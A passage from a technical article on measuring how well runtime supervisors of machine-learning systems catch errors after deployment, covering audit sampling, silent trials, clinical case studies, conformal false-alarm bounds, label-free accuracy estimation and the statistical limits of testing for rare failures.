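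The effect can be large when there are few kinds of conversation. Suppose six versions are equally good in general, and their averages over seven kinds differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, the standard error of the 7.9-point gain. The best of the six will look, on average, about 4 points better than it is. More conversations of the same seven kinds would not remove this error, but a test on new kinds would reveal it.

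Publishing a benchmark has a similar effect, because developers can then train their models on the failures in it. Feng and colleagues expect that a fixed collection of new failures would soon be out of date for this reason. MOOD stays usable because anyone who wants a comparable result has to train a supervisor on the same restricted training set.

The drawback is that MOOD then measures a method of building supervisors rather than a finished one. A company that knows about seven kinds of failure should train its guard model on all seven, which leaves none to test it on. It can still train other versions that each leave out one kind, test them on the kind they left out, and use the results as a guide to how the deployed guard model might handle unfamiliar failures.

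## What can be measured once a supervisor is in use?

Once a supervisor is in use, its developers can measure it on the inputs the system actually receives instead of stand-ins. Weiss and Tonella recommend evaluating repeatedly on the real system, starting with a comparison of several uncertainty scores during alpha and beta testing, when staff and early users try the product.

To measure how well a supervisor works in use, the system has to store its inputs, or a random sample of them, with the supervisor's score for each. Scores are more useful than decisions alone because developers can use them to work out which inputs a different threshold would have rejected. If the system stores only rejected inputs to save space, developers can't find the errors among the inputs the supervisor accepted.

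Someone also has to establish the correct answers, and should do so without seeing the supervisor's scores. A reviewer who knows that the supervisor was confident may check an answer less carefully and miss an error, which would make the supervisor look better than it is.

### From counting alarms to counting misses

Suppose a system processes 1,000,000 inputs and the model is wrong on 10,000 of them. The supervisor rejects 6,000 of the wrong answers, along with 60,000 right ones. The table lists what developers can measure, starting with the easiest.

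| Quantity | Correct answers needed for | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs rejected | No inputs | 6.6% |
| Share of alarms that are correct (precision) | Rejected inputs | 9.1% |
| Missed failures | Accepted inputs | 4,000 |
| Detection rate | Both | 60% |

Developers can calculate the share of inputs rejected from the logs and follow it hour by hour. Waymo added an alert for sudden jumps in requests after the San Francisco blackout, and it uses a count of this kind. But the cause of a change is often unclear. If the share rose from 6.6% to 8%, the model's error rate might have risen from 1% to 3.6%, or the false alarm rate might have risen from 6.1% to 7.5%. And if a new condition causes errors that the supervisor does not detect, the share may not change.

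Reviewing the alarms gives the precision, 6,000/66,000 = 9.1%, but not the detection rate. The precision would be the same if the supervisor had missed 400 errors, for a detection rate of 94%, or 40,000, for a detection rate of 13%. Developers may still review only the alarms, because they already have them. They might then raise the threshold, since ten out of eleven alarms are false. That would probably improve the precision, but nobody would see the additional misses.

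To estimate the misses, the developers need an audit sample, a random sample of inputs, including accepted ones, that people label independently of the supervisor. Suppose they label 2,000 of the 934,000 accepted inputs and find nine errors. That error rate of 0.45% suggests about 4,200 misses in total and a detection rate of 6,000/10,200, or 59%. Because nine is a small count, the 95% interval for the error rate is wide, from about 0.21% to 0.85%. There could therefore be between 1,900 and 8,000 misses, and the detection rate could be between about 43% and 76%.

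This calculation assumes that someone has reviewed all 66,000 alarms, so the number of caught errors is known to be 6,000. Reviewing a random 2,000 alarms instead would give an estimate of 6,000 plus or minus about 830, and most of the uncertainty would still come from the misses. The interval also assumes that the 2,000 accepted inputs are independent, which consecutive frames from one drive are not, because a single patch of fog may affect hundreds of them.

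### Which accepted inputs to label

A random audit uses nearly all its labels on correct answers. Auditors can find more errors with the same number of labels by concentrating on accepted inputs with scores just below the threshold.

Suppose 84,000 of the accepted inputs have such borderline scores and contain 3,000 of the misses, while the other 850,000 contain 1,000. The auditors label 1,000 random inputs from each group. Each borderline input they label then represents 84 inputs, and each low-scoring one represents 850. If they find 36 errors in the borderline group and one in the other, they estimate

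36 × 84 + 1 × 850 = 3,874 misses.

The weights are essential because, without them, 37 errors in 2,000 labels would give a misleading estimate of more than 17,000 misses. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 1,050 misses, compared with 1,360 for a simple random sample of 2,000. A simple random sample would need about 3,400 labels to be as precise.

This advantage depends on the supervisor giving most of its misses fairly high scores. If it gives low scores to inputs from an unexpected condition, so that 3,000 of the 4,000 misses are in the low-scoring group, the standard error of the weighted estimate is about 1,620, which is larger than for simple random sampling. The estimate would still be right on average, because every input had a known chance of selection. Auditors who labelled only borderline inputs could not find those 3,000 misses. An audit meant to reveal unexpected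 conditions should therefore still choose a substantial share of its inputs at random.

### Silent running and delayed outcomes

Developers can also measure a system before anyone relies on it by using silent running, or shadow mode, in which the system processes real inputs but nobody acts on its outputs. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, data from this stage reflect the true mix of cases, equipment and working practices, which older training data may not.

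Researchers can sometimes get correct answers by waiting for the outcome. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted at admission how long patients would stay. It ran for six months on 1,052 admissions while the hospital hid its predictions from clinicians, and the researchers then compared the predictions with the actual stays. When waiting doesn't reveal the answer, people have to supply the labels. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an evaluation of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service in which reviewers examined the hidden outputs afterwards.

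A supervisor can also run silently, logging which inputs it would have rejected without affecting the rest of the system. Developers can then see what happens after both the inputs it would have rejected and those it would have accepted. This is safe only if something else prevents harm, such as a clinician who makes the decision anyway.

Delayed outcomes are useful because they cover both accepted and rejected inputs, but they don't always show whether an answer was right. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) studies a language model built into a hospital's electronic records. A second model predicts, before the language model replies, whether the user will reject the answer. Over 4.5 months of user feedback, its AUROC was 0.719. This shows that a supervisor can learn something useful from live feedback, but a user's rejection is not the same as an error, since a clinician may be satisfied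 with a convincing wrong answer and the feedback would then count it as a success.

### A sepsis alarm in two emergency departments

COMPOSER, a neural network used at the University of California San Diego, predicts whether an emergency patient will develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) within four hours. It includes a supervisor that compares the patient's data with the training data and marks the case "indeterminate" if the two differ too much. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER's use in two emergency departments.

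Before COMPOSER launched in December 2022, it ran silently while physicians reviewed its outputs in real time, and the developers adjusted it in response. Once live, it sent nurses an average of 235 alerts a month. A dashboard compares the median of each input with limits taken from the training data, a check that needs no labels. The team also calculates sensitivity (the detection rate for sepsis) and precision biweekly from patients' records. Performance had not fallen far enough to trigger retraining.

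During the first five months, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without the alerts. The study had no randomized control group, so other changes may have contributed. The result is also for the whole system, so it does not show how much the supervisor contributed. Boussina and colleagues cite an earlier finding that marking unfamiliar cases as indeterminate reduced false alarms by 75%. But the article does not report how many patients COMPOSER marked indeterminate in live use, how many of those had sepsis, or how often it was wrong about the patients its supervisor accepted. So the supervisor's missed failures remain unmeasured, even though the team regularly checks how many sepsis cases the system misses.

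### When the response to an alarm hides the outcome

Acting on an alarm can change the evidence about whether it was right. The San Diego study counts patients as having sepsis if their organ function worsens around the time of a suspected infection. An infection counts as suspected if doctors took a blood culture and gave intravenous antibiotics for at least four days. If an alert leads to early treatment that prevents organ damage, the records may show a false alarm. If an alert leads doctors to order tests and antibiotics they would not otherwise have ordered, a patient may meet the definition partly because of the alert.

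In a car, the effect is even stronger. When the driver takes over after an alarm and the car stays on the road, nobody knows whether it would otherwise have crashed. Engineers can still measure the network's prediction error on the frame that caused the alarm by labeling that frame and checking the network's steering angle. But the later frames come from the driver's path, not the network's, so engineers can only estimate by simulation whether the error would have caused a crash.

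Developers can ignore a small random sample of alarms where errors are harmless, as in a photo-sorting service, but not in a car on a public road. If the system in the earlier example used a random 1% of the answers behind its 66,000 alarms, about 60 of those 660 answers would be wrong, and the developers could observe the consequences.

*AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials and causal off-policy evaluation before expensive randomized trials in medicine. Off-policy evaluation is a statistical method that uses records of past decisions to estimate what a different decision rule would have achieved. It works best when the records contain similar cases that people handled differently. If a supervisor stops every input that scores above its threshold, the records don't show what happens when such an input goes ahead, so the estimate has to rest on assumptions.

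### Comparing supervisors on the same inputs

Comparing supervisors is fairer when they all run on the same live inputs, because differences in the conditions they met can't explain why one did better. Only one of them has to control the system, and the others can run without affecting it. Weiss and Tonella's software, Uncertainty Wizard, calculates several uncertainty scores from the same network with little extra computation.

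Comparing two supervisors also takes fewer labels than measuring each one's detection rate separately. Suppose both run on the same million inputs, and a review of their alarms finds 6,000 errors for the first and 7,500 for the second. The total number of errors is the same for both, so the second's detection rate is 7,500/6,000 = 1.25 times the first's, even if nobody knows either rate. Developers would still have to check that the second doesn't detect more errors by raising many more false alarms.

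Comparing the errors two supervisors catch puts an upper limit on each one's detection rate. If the first caught 6,000 errors and the second caught 7,500, with 5,000 caught by both, the model made at least 8,500 errors. The first supervisor's detection rate is therefore at most 6,000/8,500, or 71%. Errors that both accepted go undetected without an audit sample. Supervisors of similar design may miss many of the same errors, as the guard models in the ensemble did in the tests on withheld failures.

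*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of the San Diego sepsis alarm on the same 754 emergency visits, of which 139 involved sepsis. Two versions used a language model to read the clinical notes when COMPOSER's score was in the uncertain range of 0.5 to 0.75. In one, the language model looked only for signs of sepsis. In the other, it also looked for signs of conditions that resemble sepsis, and the system ranked the possible diagnoses.

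| Version | Sepsis cases caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone | 70.8% | 25.1% |
| With a check for sepsis | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| With a check for sepsis and similar conditions | 70.8% | 58.2% |

The last version caught as many cases as COMPOSER alone, with about a quarter as many false alarms per patient hour. This is strong evidence that the second check helped on these patients. However, the figures measure how well the alarm works as a whole, not how well it recognizes unfamiliar patients.

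Two clinicians also reviewed the records of 50 patients whose alarms had counted as false. They agreed that 31 had a suspected bacterial infection at the time, so many of these alarms may have been useful. The study's sepsis labels come from applying standard criteria to patient records, and Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that these criteria have limited accuracy. The study doesn't report a similar review of patients without an alarm, so the clinicians' review could not reveal sepsis cases among them that the criteria had missed.

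### A random audit of eye screening

In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) report an audit that included patients whom the system had cleared. The system, ARDA, detects eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina and had screened more than 600,000 people. It rejects photographs that it classifies as ungradable and refers those patients to a specialist, along with patients in whom it detects moderate or worse disease.

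About once a quarter, the researchers drew roughly 400 images at random from all uses of the system, whether or not it had referred the patient. Three ophthalmologists graded each image. The final analysis covers 4,537 patients at 45 sites and required at least 13,600 gradings.

This audit measured missed cases directly. ARDA failed to refer 3.7% of patients with sight-threatening disease. It referred all 146 patients with the most severe forms, although it had graded four of them as moderate. This result is encouraging, but a system with a true miss rate of 1% would still have a 23% chance of missing none of the 146.

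The results may be somewhat optimistic because the study included only images on which all three graders reached a consensus. Images that experts disagree on are probably harder for the software too. The graders also worked from photographs, which can show less than a full eye examination.

The audit also covered the supervisor, here the check for ungradable images. ARDA rejected 947 images (20.9%), while the graders considered 596 (13.1%) ungradable. Even if ARDA rejected all 596, it also rejected 351 that the graders considered gradable, so at most 63% of its rejections matched their judgement.

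Rejecting a readable image is not necessarily a mistake. The developers made the check strict so that the disease model would receive better images, and the model might have misread some of those 351. But the strictness affects older patients more. ARDA rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people.

### Separate estimates for each situation

An audit that covers all conditions together can hide a weakness in a rare one. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method that keeps a separate estimate for every situation, such as fog at dawn or rain at night. Each estimate starts from an assumption about the success rate and changes as results arrive. With the method's default settings, r successes and s failures in a situation give an estimated success rate of

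(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

A single failure therefore gives an estimate of 33% instead of 0%. The estimate's uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2), which is 67% after one result and falls towards zero as results accumulate.

The system may be unable to identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns a probability of 80% to rain and 20% to dry weather when a failure occurs, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. To get an overall figure, CUBICS weights each situation's estimate by how often that situation occurs.

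Herd and colleagues tested CUBICS on an object detector using labelled road images, and counted how many of the people in the images the detector found.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The overall rate of 65% does not show the poor result in fog. That result is uncertain because it comes from only 22 cases, but engineers can use it to decide where to collect more data or restrict the system's use. Developers could use the same method to count the wrong answers a supervisor accepts in each situation.

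No test has yet shown that CUBICS works on a deployed system. Besides the road images, the tests used a simulation of 5,000 operating cycles with known failure rates. Operators could record a detector's outputs without acting on them, but someone would still have to label the people it missed.

The estimates for rare situations are also sensitive to sorting errors. If ten typical clear-day cases were counted as fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate for that situation would rise from 25% to about 37%. Dividing conditions more finely makes small counts common. Ten properties with three values each produce 59,049 situations, most of which would have little or no data.

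CUBICS also gives old results the same weight as new ones, so it may react slowly when a system's performance changes. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the overall estimate doesn't account for situations nobody has defined. An unexpected condition may end up in an existing category, where its failures are mixed with the others. If a new kind of road sign causes detection errors on clear days, for example, CUBICS records them as clear-day failures. Engineers have to look at the individual errors to find the cause.

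### Current practice and rules

Few studies measure monitors in real use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry publications. Only 13.2% evaluated their approach in an industrial setting or with practitioners, while 52.9% relied on laboratory experiments and similar tests, and 23.5% proposed a solution without a proper evaluation. Evaluating monitoring methods was a main goal of just two publications.

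Nearly half of the publications in the review described monitoring methods that do not need correct labels. These methods are useful when labels are slow or expensive to obtain, but they cannot be used to count missed failures directly. The review excluded work on large language models and papers that only present a new OOD detector, so it does not cover everything that developers of supervisors do.

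Medicine has more published field evidence, but no settled procedure for collecting it. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that silent trials vary widely in method and that there is little direct evidence of how organizations monitor models in routine use. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, which summarizes earlier reviews, found that experts widely recommend monitoring but that standards don't specify which metrics to use, how often to review them or what result should lead to action.

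Hodge and colleagues connect the monitoring of autonomous systems to the safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. They say the system should log any evidence that would invalidate this argument, and that developers should plan in advance how to respond to alerts.

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime. The act leaves cars and aircraft largely to separate legislation. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to report safety-related occurrences in service, and a 2014 EU regulation requires aviation staff and organizations to report occurrences that may pose a significant safety risk. Incident reports can reveal a condition that nobody foresaw, but they do not provide a detection rate, because there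 may be nothing to report when a supervisor accepts a wrong answer and no harm follows.

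## What can validation in production guarantee, and what can it not?

Incident reports can't show that a supervisor misses few failures, but a random audit can, within limits. Suppose reviewers label n random accepted inputs and find no wrong answers. If p is the true share of wrong answers among all accepted inputs, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when

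p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

so the reviewers can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. In the earlier example, an audit of 2,000 accepted inputs found nine errors. If it had found none, the bound would have been 0.15%, and the 934,000 accepted inputs could still have contained 1,400 missed failures.

### What a clean audit assumes

The bound holds if the sampled inputs are independent, the reviewers recognize every wrong answer, the sample size doesn't depend on the results so far, and the mix of conditions stays the same. Audits can violate any of these assumptions. If the 2,000 inputs are frames from only 20 drives, and the model tends to be right or wrong for a whole drive, the number of independent results is closer to 20 than to 2,000, and the bound rises from 0.15% to about 14%. If the reviewers instead overlook a fifth of the errors, the bound rises to 0.19%.

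A change in the mix of accepted inputs can do more damage. Suppose one accepted input in 1,000 comes from a condition in which the model is always wrong. A sample of 2,000 has a 13.5% chance of containing no such input, so the audit may find no errors. If the condition later grows to 5% of accepted inputs, at least 5% of accepted answers will be wrong, which is over 30 times the bound.

A claim about the detection rate requires a sample of failures, including those the supervisor missed. To show with 95% confidence that a supervisor catches at least 99% of one kind of failure, reviewers need 299 independent cases with none missed, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. If the supervisor misses one, they need 473 cases in total. Even a supervisor that catches 99.5% of these failures has only a 22% chance of catching all 299.

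If this kind of failure occurs once per million inputs, collecting 299 cases takes about 299 million inputs. If reviewers can find the missed cases only by labeling random inputs, they would have to label all 299 million.

### How often will new conditions appear?

An audit can also provide an estimate of how often the system will encounter conditions that nobody has recorded yet. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If N₁ conditions appeared exactly once among n inputs, the probability that the next input comes from an unseen condition is about

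N₁ / n.

If an input's condition appears nowhere else in the record, that input would have surprised someone who had seen only the other inputs. When 40 conditions appear once each in 100,000 inputs, this is true of 40 inputs, so about 0.04% of future inputs should come from unseen conditions.

The estimate has a standard error of roughly √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where N₂ is the number of conditions that appeared exactly twice. If N₂ is 20, the 95% range is about 0.02% to 0.06%.

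This helps estimate the share of inputs that come from conditions absent from the record, which no benchmark can provide. Missed failures in those conditions can make up no more than that share of all inputs, about 400 per million here. But the estimate does not show whether the supervisor will catch any failures in those conditions, or how serious a miss would be, which could range from a spoiled photo album to an injury.

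The estimate also assumes that inputs are independent draws from a world that does not change. This year's count cannot reflect a type of road sign introduced next year. Consecutive video frames are also not independent. A strange condition that lasts ten seconds at 30 frames per second appears in 300 frames, so it is not counted as seen once. Suppose the 100,000 frames come from 1,000 drives, and 40 conditions each appeared on one drive for ten seconds. Counting frames gives an estimate of zero, while counting drives gives about four new conditions per 100 drives.

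Reviewers also have to agree on what counts as a condition. If they record light, patchy and freezing fog separately, they will find more conditions that occur once than if they record all three as fog. A system that sorts inputs into fixed categories, as CUBICS does, may never count a new condition.

### Conformal tests bound false alarms

Conformal methods can turn any score into a test with a guaranteed false alarm rate. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) study such tests for outliers. Developers set aside n nominal inputs that played no part in training and calculate their scores. When a new input arrives, its p-value is

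p = (1 + number of set-aside scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

The supervisor rejects the input if p is at most ε, the chosen false alarm rate. With 99 set-aside inputs and an ε of 5%, it rejects a new input if no more than four of them score as high or higher.

If the new input is nominal, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it is in the top five 5% of the time. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, whereas SelfOracle's gamma curve has to fit the scores. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) adds a lower limit on the false alarm rate. If no two scores tie, the rate is less than 1/(n + 1) below ε, so the control is almost exact.

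The argument requires new nominal inputs to be exchangeable with the set-aside ones, the same assumption as for withheld conditions. Set-aside images from summer are not exchangeable with new images from winter. Ordinary winter scenes may score higher than summer ones, which can raise the false alarm rate well above ε.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With a single set of 99 inputs, the true false alarm rate could easily be 2% or 10% instead of 5%. With 9,999 inputs, it would usually be between 4.6% and 5.4%. Bates and colleagues also provide a stricter calibration whose guarantee holds with high probability for the set in use, and a bound on any detector's false alarm rate that covers all thresholds at once.

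None of this guarantees that the supervisor will detect unexpected inputs. A supervisor that ignores the input and uses a random number as its score meets the conformal guarantee, with 5% false alarms, but catches only 5% of unexpected inputs. A score that makes an unexpected condition look especially normal also meets the guarantee and may never detect that condition.

Researchers who use these tests acknowledge this. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates a robot monitor this way and states that the calibration does not guarantee that the monitor will detect failures, or that it will raise few false alarms when the robot succeeds in unfamiliar conditions. Such guarantees would require assumptions about those conditions or examples of failures. The monitor detected failures well in experiments, but that result depends on which failures the experiments included.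 *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which tests for harmful changes in the inputs to models for tabular data, likewise proves an upper limit on false alarms but leaves a detailed analysis of detection to future work.

Developers can bound a supervisor's miss rate if they calibrate it on examples of what it should catch. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) does this for a camera alarm. Fires are a known kind of event, so a developer can collect pictures of them. But the bound covers only future fires that are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. If the data contain only wood fires, the bound might not cover a burning battery.

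### Recalibrating without labels

When conditions drift, developers could recalibrate on recent inputs to keep the false alarm rate on target, but those inputs may include some that the supervisor should reject. This ambiguity explains Balachandran's 69% limit on detection, mentioned earlier.

If 5% of the stream is OOD and looks just like the most unusual 10% of nominal inputs, these lookalikes together make up 5% + 95% × 10% = 14.5% of the stream. All of them could be nominal after a harmless change, so a supervisor with a false alarm limit of 10% can reject only 10/14.5, or 69%, of them. In general, with an OOD share π and a false alarm limit α, the ceiling in the worst case is

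α / (π + α(1 − π)).

Tightening the false alarm limit from 10% to 1% lowers the ceiling to only 17%. Balachandran's recalibration method kept false alarms within the limit in every tested case of drift and retained a median of 63% to 67% of the detection power of an idealized version. Better engineering could therefore add little in the worst case, but it could add more when the OOD inputs are easier to distinguish.

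### Can unlabelled data reveal a loss of accuracy?

Labels are expensive, so many researchers try to estimate accuracy from the model's confidence on unlabelled inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this is impossible in general, even with perfect knowledge of the original data and unlimited unlabelled inputs from deployment. To determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy, researchers must assume enough about how the data changed to leave only one possible relation between inputs and correct answers.

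For example, suppose a classifier calls patients ill if their scans show a shadow. In the original data, half the patients were ill, and a shadow appeared on 90% of scans from ill patients and 30% of scans from healthy ones. The classifier was therefore right 80% of the time. At a new hospital, 36% of scans show a shadow.

One explanation is that the scans have changed but a shadow means the same as before, so 75% of patients with a shadow and 12.5% of those without one are ill. Accuracy is then 0.36 × 75% + 0.64 × 87.5% = 83%. Another is that only 10% of the new patients are ill, with shadows as common in each group as before. Accuracy is then 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%. Unlabelled scans would look the same under both explanations, however many the hospital collects. A modest number of labels would distinguish the two, because 35% of patients are ill under the first explanation and 10%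 under the second.

If only the correct answers change, the inputs and the model's outputs stay the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) acknowledges that detecting such a change requires labels. A bank would face this problem if criminals began making payments that look exactly like those of its honest customers.

Garg and colleagues nevertheless offer a practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence. If the classifier is wrong on 8% of labelled validation images, the method finds the confidence level that 8% of those images fall below. If 15% of deployed images fall below the same level, it estimates the error rate at 15%. In their tests, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method assumes that the share of images below this level still matches the error rate after deployment,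 and a new class that the model labels confidently would violate this assumption.

### What newer label-free methods assume

Later methods are more accurate or answer a narrower question, but each still depends on an assumption about the change. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, which adjusts confidence separately for each class. This matters when a class is rare, because a model that misses every case of a rare disease can still be nearly 100% accurate. MOVAL can also estimate sensitivity, the share of true cases found. Across 6,572 test settings, its estimation error was lower than that of earlier methods, by 43% on real-world classification tasks and by more than half on tasks that involve outlining regions in images. It assumes that the adjustments made on the original data remain valid, and it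 mainly addresses changes in how the data were acquired, such as a different scanner.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) instead uses the class frequencies in the training labels as a reference. Most of its estimates of the error rate were within 10 percentage points of the true rate. That is accurate enough to detect a collapse in performance, but not a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3%.

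The suitability filter of Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) tests whether a model's accuracy on a new user's data is at most a chosen margin below its accuracy on the test data. It combines 12 signals, such as softmax confidence, to estimate the probability that each answer is right, then compares the averages for the two datasets. Its starting hypothesis is that accuracy has fallen by more than this margin. Unless the evidence against this is strong, the result is "inconclusive", so a lack of data is not treated as evidence that the model is accurate enough.

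Pouget and colleagues prove a limit on how often the filter wrongly approves a model, but their proof assumes that developers know how far off the filter's estimated probabilities are on both the original data and the user's data. They suggest collecting a small labelled sample from the user, so the guarantee depends on some labels even though the filter itself is label-free.

In nearly 29,000 experiments with satellite images, the filter never approved a model whose accuracy had dropped by more than 3 points. Those experiments reuse the same 46 sets of user images with different calibration sets, test sets and trained models, so they cover far fewer kinds of change than there are experiments. The method also assumes that only the inputs have changed and that users submit representative data. It monitors average accuracy, so it could approve a model that fails in a rare condition.

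### Disagreement as a warning sign

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between models instead of confidence. Its method, D3M, samples many plausible versions of a network's last layer and records the largest share of inputs on which any one version disagrees with the deployed model. D3M raises an alarm if this share is higher than in 90% of nominal batches.

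The table shows how often it detected three changes known to reduce accuracy, by number of unlabelled inputs. The last column gives the result for a version of the Mahalanobis detector with 50 inputs. The false alarm target was 10%.

| Change | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 20 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Mahalanobis, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 66% |
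| New photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes | 40% | 45% | 74% | 4% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% | 89% |

The new photographs were collected to imitate CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis detector scored them as no more unusual than nominal ones, although the classifier makes more errors on them. D3M detected the difference about three-quarters of the time. Its results on the heart patients were unstable, and its detection rate with 50 inputs had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs.

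The theory behind D3M is weaker than these results. It assumes that the rule for correct answers has not changed and that the input distribution has shifted by at most κ. Under these assumptions, a rise in disagreement of at least 2(κ + ε) implies a loss of accuracy, where ε bounds the errors on nominal data. But a shift of at most κ can change the frequency of any event, including disagreement between two given models, by at most κ. Disagreement therefore can't rise by 2(κ + ε) under any real shift, so the proof does not establish that an alarm means lower accuracy.

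Nguyen and colleagues also describe a case in which a larger sample doesn't help detect a real decline. If the plausible versions disagree with the deployed model at least as much on nominal inputs as on the new ones, the detection rate is at most on the order of the false alarm rate. They recommend training the original model well, because this leaves less room for disagreement on nominal data.

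### What a few labels add

In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labels can make up for the lost information. They study classifiers that return a set of possible answers, which should include the right one at a chosen rate for every class. Without labels from the new environment, the same data can come from two possible environments that require different thresholds for including an answer. A rule that achieves the chosen rate for every class in both must return unnecessarily large sets in one of them.

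A labelled audit removes this ambiguity. The method needs at least 57 random labelled examples per class to give 95% confidence that, for every one of ten classes, it includes the right answer at least 90% of the time. With fewer examples of a class, it includes that class in every answer, which is safe but uninformative. The calculation is the same as for a clean audit, but with a stricter confidence level because ten claims have to hold at once. For a rare class that accounts for one input in 10,000, collecting 57 examples takes about 570,000 random inputs.

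Labels can also support continuous monitoring. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents PPRM, a method that has a second model label most inputs and uses a few correctly labelled ones to measure and remove the bias. It limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, without assuming anything about how conditions change or how accurate the second model is. Developers can check it at every step without weakening this guarantee, which they can't do with an ordinary fixed-size audit. The correctly labelled inputs must still be a random sample of what the system receives at that moment.

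In one test, the researchers gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images, with one correct label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error rate since the start crossed the permitted limit at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the correct labels raised one at about step 800. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the test. These runs allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and allowing a lower chance would generally mean a longer delay.

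Averaging since the start causes a further delay. Suppose a model runs for T steps at its normal error rate, which then rises by J. The average exceeds a tolerance e only after

eT / (J − e)

more steps. If the rate rises by 20 points after 10,000 good steps and the tolerance is 5 points, the average takes about 3,300 steps to cross the limit, even if someone labels every input perfectly. A long record of good results therefore makes this kind of monitor slower to react to a sudden failure. Developers can restart the average regularly, but each restart also discards evidence.

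### When evidence expires

A measured detection rate applies to a particular model, supervisor and threshold, used by particular people in a particular setting. If any of them changes, developers can reuse only some of the evidence.

| What changes | What remains useful | What developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Labels and logged scores | A new calculation, provided the labels cover inputs on both sides of the threshold |
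| Model or supervisor | Stored inputs and their correct answers | New answers and scores for those inputs |
| Users or environment | The old result, as a rough starting estimate | New inputs and labels |
| Rule for correct answers | Stored inputs | New labels |

Stored inputs lose much of their value as a test if developers retrain the model on them. They are also incomplete for a system whose actions affect what it sees next. A new driving network would have taken the car to slightly different places, which the old recordings do not show.

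Frequent updates can prevent evidence from accumulating. Suppose a fleet processes a million inputs a day and one in a million contains the failure. The 299 cases would take about ten months to collect. If the developers change the model every month, each version meets about 30 new cases. Even if the supervisor catches all 30, this shows only that it catches at least 90% of such failures. Replaying stored cases on each new version helps when the inputs don't depend on the model's actions.

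Developers can also learn from a failure by adding the condition to the training data or changing the fallback. This protects the next person who encounters the condition. Waymo's new alert may shorten the next jam of stranded cars, but an ambulance in San Francisco had already lost 40 minutes before the alert was introduced. In a fleet, the first occurrence may affect hundreds of machines at once, because they run the same software and meet the same condition before anyone can send an update.

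### Failures too rare to test for

Testing a system long enough to show that its most dangerous failures are sufficiently rare is impractical, even if nothing changes. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Civil aviation commonly aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from a critical system. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one copy of the system, or 342 years for 1,000 copies running in parallel.

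Butler and Finelli also argued that redundancy does not avoid the problem, because programs written separately can fail on the same difficult inputs. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 cases will both fail on one case in a million only if their failures are independent, and showing that they are would take as much testing as showing that the whole system is safe.

The same objection applies to a model and its supervisor. A developer might find that the model gives one wrong answer per 1,000 inputs and that the supervisor misses one wrong answer in 1,000, then expect one undetected wrong answer per million inputs. That estimate holds only if the supervisor's miss rate stays the same in new conditions. If one input in 10,000 comes from a condition in which the model always answers wrongly and the supervisor always misses it, undetected wrong answers are about 100 times as common as expected.

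Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian statistics. If every failure rate is equally plausible at the start and a system then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it survives another s hours is

t / (t + s).

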